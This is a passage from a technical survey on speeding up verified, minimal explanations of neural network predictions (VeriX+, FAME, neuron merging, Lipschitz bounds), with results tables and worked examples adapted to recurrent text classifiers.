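$$\text{sensitivity}(i) = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(i)}),$$

where $f_c$ is the network's confidence in the predicted label and $x^{(i)}$ is the input with feature $i$ replaced. The choice of replacement matters. VeriX sets the pixels of traffic signs to zero, but it inverts those of digits, because most background pixels in a digit are already zero. A text classifier would need a replacement vector for each word, perhaps a neighbour from its perturbation set. Ranking 50 words would take only 51 runs of the network, which is negligible next to a verification query.

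VeriX also keeps the counterexample for every feature that stays in the explanation. Each one is a counterfactual that shows how changing that feature and the free ones would alter the prediction. A complete verifier provides these counterexamples without extra computation, but a search with POPQORN or PROVER would have to get them from attacks.

VeriX+, a later version, uses fewer queries. According to *FAME*, it splits the remaining features and looks for batches of consecutive ones that it can free together. Suppose only the fifth of eight words is necessary. A search by halves frees words 1 to 4 in one query, fails on words 5 to 8, then on words 5 and 6, then on word 5 alone, and then frees word 6 in one query and words 7 and 8 in another. That takes six queries instead of eight. With 64 words and one necessary word, it takes at most 12. The search saves fewer queries as the explanation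 grows, because each necessary word causes its own series of failed queries.

This search only needs a recurrent verifier that can free several words together. But larger batches give looser bounds, so an incomplete verifier may fail to verify a safe batch, which forces the search to split it.

The third idea depends more on the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons that behave alike, such as sigmoid units whose values all stay close to 1. It replaces them with an interval that covers every value they could have produced, so any explanation robust for the smaller network is also robust for the original.

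The search begins with 10% of the neurons. If a check fails, it runs the small network's counterexample on the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the merging was too coarse, so the search restores another 10% of the neurons and tries again. In principle it reaches the same explanation as the ordinary greedy search, because it can always return to the full network.

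| Images | Time, original network | Time, merged networks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% |

Merging helped more when the search was stopped early. After 100 seconds on digits, the search with merged networks had reduced the explanation to an average of 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the ordinary search. Both explanations were already robust, so a user with limited time would get a much more informative one from merging.

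The speedup nearly disappeared on a small language benchmark from VNN-COMP, where the time fell from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds and the average explanation size stayed at 6.67 features. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the network having few nonlinear activations. The perturbations apply to an embedding of the input, so the features may be coordinates of a vector rather than recognisable words.

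For an LSTM, merging would create an error that grows with the length of the text. Suppose a forget gate always lies between 0.99 and 1, and the smaller network replaces it with that interval. At least 99% of the old cell state remains after one step, but after 50 steps the share could be anywhere from 61% to 100% ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). The interval is sound, but it loses much of the information about the first word. A recurrent version might therefore need to restore gates individually instead of adding a fixed share of neurons. It would also need to merge units separately at each step, because a gate that stays near 1 for one word may not for the next.

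### Freeing words in batches

*FAME* (2026) removes the need for a feature order, at least in its main phase. Two features can each be safe to free alone but unsafe to free together, as in "brilliant brilliant", so separate checks can't justify freeing a batch. FAME instead uses the linear bounds that a verifier already computes, which give each feature's worst effect on the final scores. These effects can be added.

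Let $c$ be the predicted label and $i$ another label. Bound propagation gives a linear upper limit on the difference between their scores,

$$f_i(x') - f_c(x') \le W^i x' + w^i.$$

At the original input, this limit has the value $b^i = W^i x + w^i$, which must be negative for the method to free anything. Let $c_{i,j}$ be the most that feature $j$ can add to the limit within its perturbation set. The prediction is safe when every feature in a set $A$ is free if

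$$b^i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{i,j} \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i \ne c.$$

Each competing label therefore sets a limit of $-b^i$, and every freed feature uses up part of it. Finding the largest set of features that stays within every limit is a knapsack problem. With two labels, one can free the features that use the least first. With more labels the problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule that frees the feature whose largest share of any limit is smallest. In a single round, this rule was 9 to 12 times faster than an exact solver and left at most nine more pixels in the average explanation.

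The input "warm witty brilliant" shows how this could work for a recurrent network. All the possible inputs are positive, so the final state is the sum of the three embeddings. The sum starts at 5 and must stay at or above 3, so it can fall by at most 2. Freeing "warm" can lower it by 1, "witty" by 1 and "brilliant" by 2. The two words with the smallest effects, "warm" and "witty", can therefore be freed together, which leaves "brilliant" as the explanation. One set of bounds replaces three queries and finds the minimum explanation without an order for testing the words.

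POPQORN's final bound already contains the per-word terms this method needs. Word $t$ contributes $\varepsilon_t \|a_t\|_q$, and these contributions add up. Cert-RNN and PROVER also produce bounds that are linear in the input. A recurrent version of FAME could therefore use their LSTM relaxations unchanged, although this is an untested inference.

The main obstacle is that the bounds can be too wide. The relaxation has to allow for every feature that might be freed, and if that means all of them, $b^i$ may already be positive. FAME therefore computes bounds assuming that at most $m$ features change, without specifying which. For POPQORN, this would mean adding only the $m$ largest norm terms. After freeing a batch, FAME computes new bounds and tries to free another, and finally tests the remaining features individually or in smaller batches.

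The freed batch $A$ must contain at most $m$ features, or the assumption behind the bounds fails. The published pseudocode checks that $|A| \le m$ before it adds a feature, so $A$ could reach $m + 1$ features. An implementation should require $|A| < m$ at that point.

These are the average sizes and times on four image networks:

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
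| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels (14 s) | 225 (9 s) | 224 (14 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 (57 s) | 122 (6 s) | 114 (34 s) |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 (56 s) | 333 (5 s) | 333 (9 s) |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 (185 s) | 322 (7 s) | 322 (138 s) |

Using only bounds, FAME was up to 25 times faster than VeriX+. It lost most of that advantage on the convolutional network for signs once a complete verifier had to confirm that the explanation was minimal. Its explanations for the fully connected sign network were 19 pixels larger than those of VeriX+, although the paper claims they are consistently smaller. On the same network, a single round of FAME left only about 240 pixels, fewer than repeated rounds did. The paper doesn't explain why, even though further rounds should only free more features.

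The method would probably work less well on long texts, because relaxation errors in an LSTM build up from step to step. If the bound at the original input is already positive, the budget is negative and the first round frees nothing. A smaller $m$ would tighten the bounds but also limit the size of each batch.

### One constant for many queries

A certificate that doesn't depend on the text could save even more work. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far a change in the input can move the output:

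$$\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Hamelbeck and Schiffer compute such a constant for plain recurrent networks with tanh units. Their method, RNN-SDP, unrolls the network. Because the slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1, each unit satisfies a quadratic inequality at each step. A semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices, combines these inequalities and finds the smallest constant that can be proved from them.

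They tested 100 networks that predict water levels in three connected tanks. For one step, the certified constant was less than 1% above the largest value a gradient search found. For long sequences of up to 100 steps, the gap was about 30%. Sampling ten million random pairs of inputs gave much lower values on long sequences, because the worst cases were too rare to appear in the sample.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer don't apply the constant to explanations, but it could serve as a first check. Suppose the predicted label leads every other label by at least $\Delta$, and each free word $t$ may move by up to $\varepsilon_t$. The difference between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the change in the output vector, so the label is safe if

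$$\sqrt{2}\,L\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in A} \varepsilon_t^2} < \Delta.$$

Checking this takes almost no time, and the same $L$ works for every set of free words and every text of the same length. With $L = 1$, $\Delta = 3$ and $\varepsilon_t = 0.5$, any 17 words can be free. If the certified constant is 30% too high, the number falls to 10. The greedy search could free that many words without calling a verifier.

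However, the constant does not identify which words matter. If all the perturbation sets have the same size, every choice of 17 words passes the test, including one that frees the only words expressing an opinion. The constant is therefore useful for skipping the first few queries once the words have been chosen by a sensitivity ranking, but not for finding explanations on its own.

Separate constants for each position would give a tighter bound. In the one-unit network, each input can change the final state by at most its own change, so every position has a constant of 1. "Warm" and "witty" together can then lower the state by at most 2, which is within the margin. A single constant for all three words is $\sqrt{3}$, which gives a possible drop of $\sqrt{3} \times \sqrt{2} = 2.45$ and exceeds the margin. But even separate constants would treat "brilliant" and "the" alike if they occurred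 at the same position, because a global constant must cover every possible input. Hamelbeck and Schiffer tried restricting the inputs to a known range, but this tightened the constant by only 1.1% on average.

The method also has limits for text. The matrix in the program has one row for every input number and every hidden unit at every step. A 50-word text with five-number embeddings and 64 hidden units would need 3,514 rows, and solving a semidefinite program of that size may take a lot of computation, even if it has to run only once per text length. The tested networks had also been trained to keep the recurrent weights small enough for the effects of old disturbances to fade. Without such training, the constant may grow with every word until it is too large to prove anything. LSTMs would need a further extension, because the slope of the product of a gate and a cell state depends on the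 cell state and has no fixed limit.
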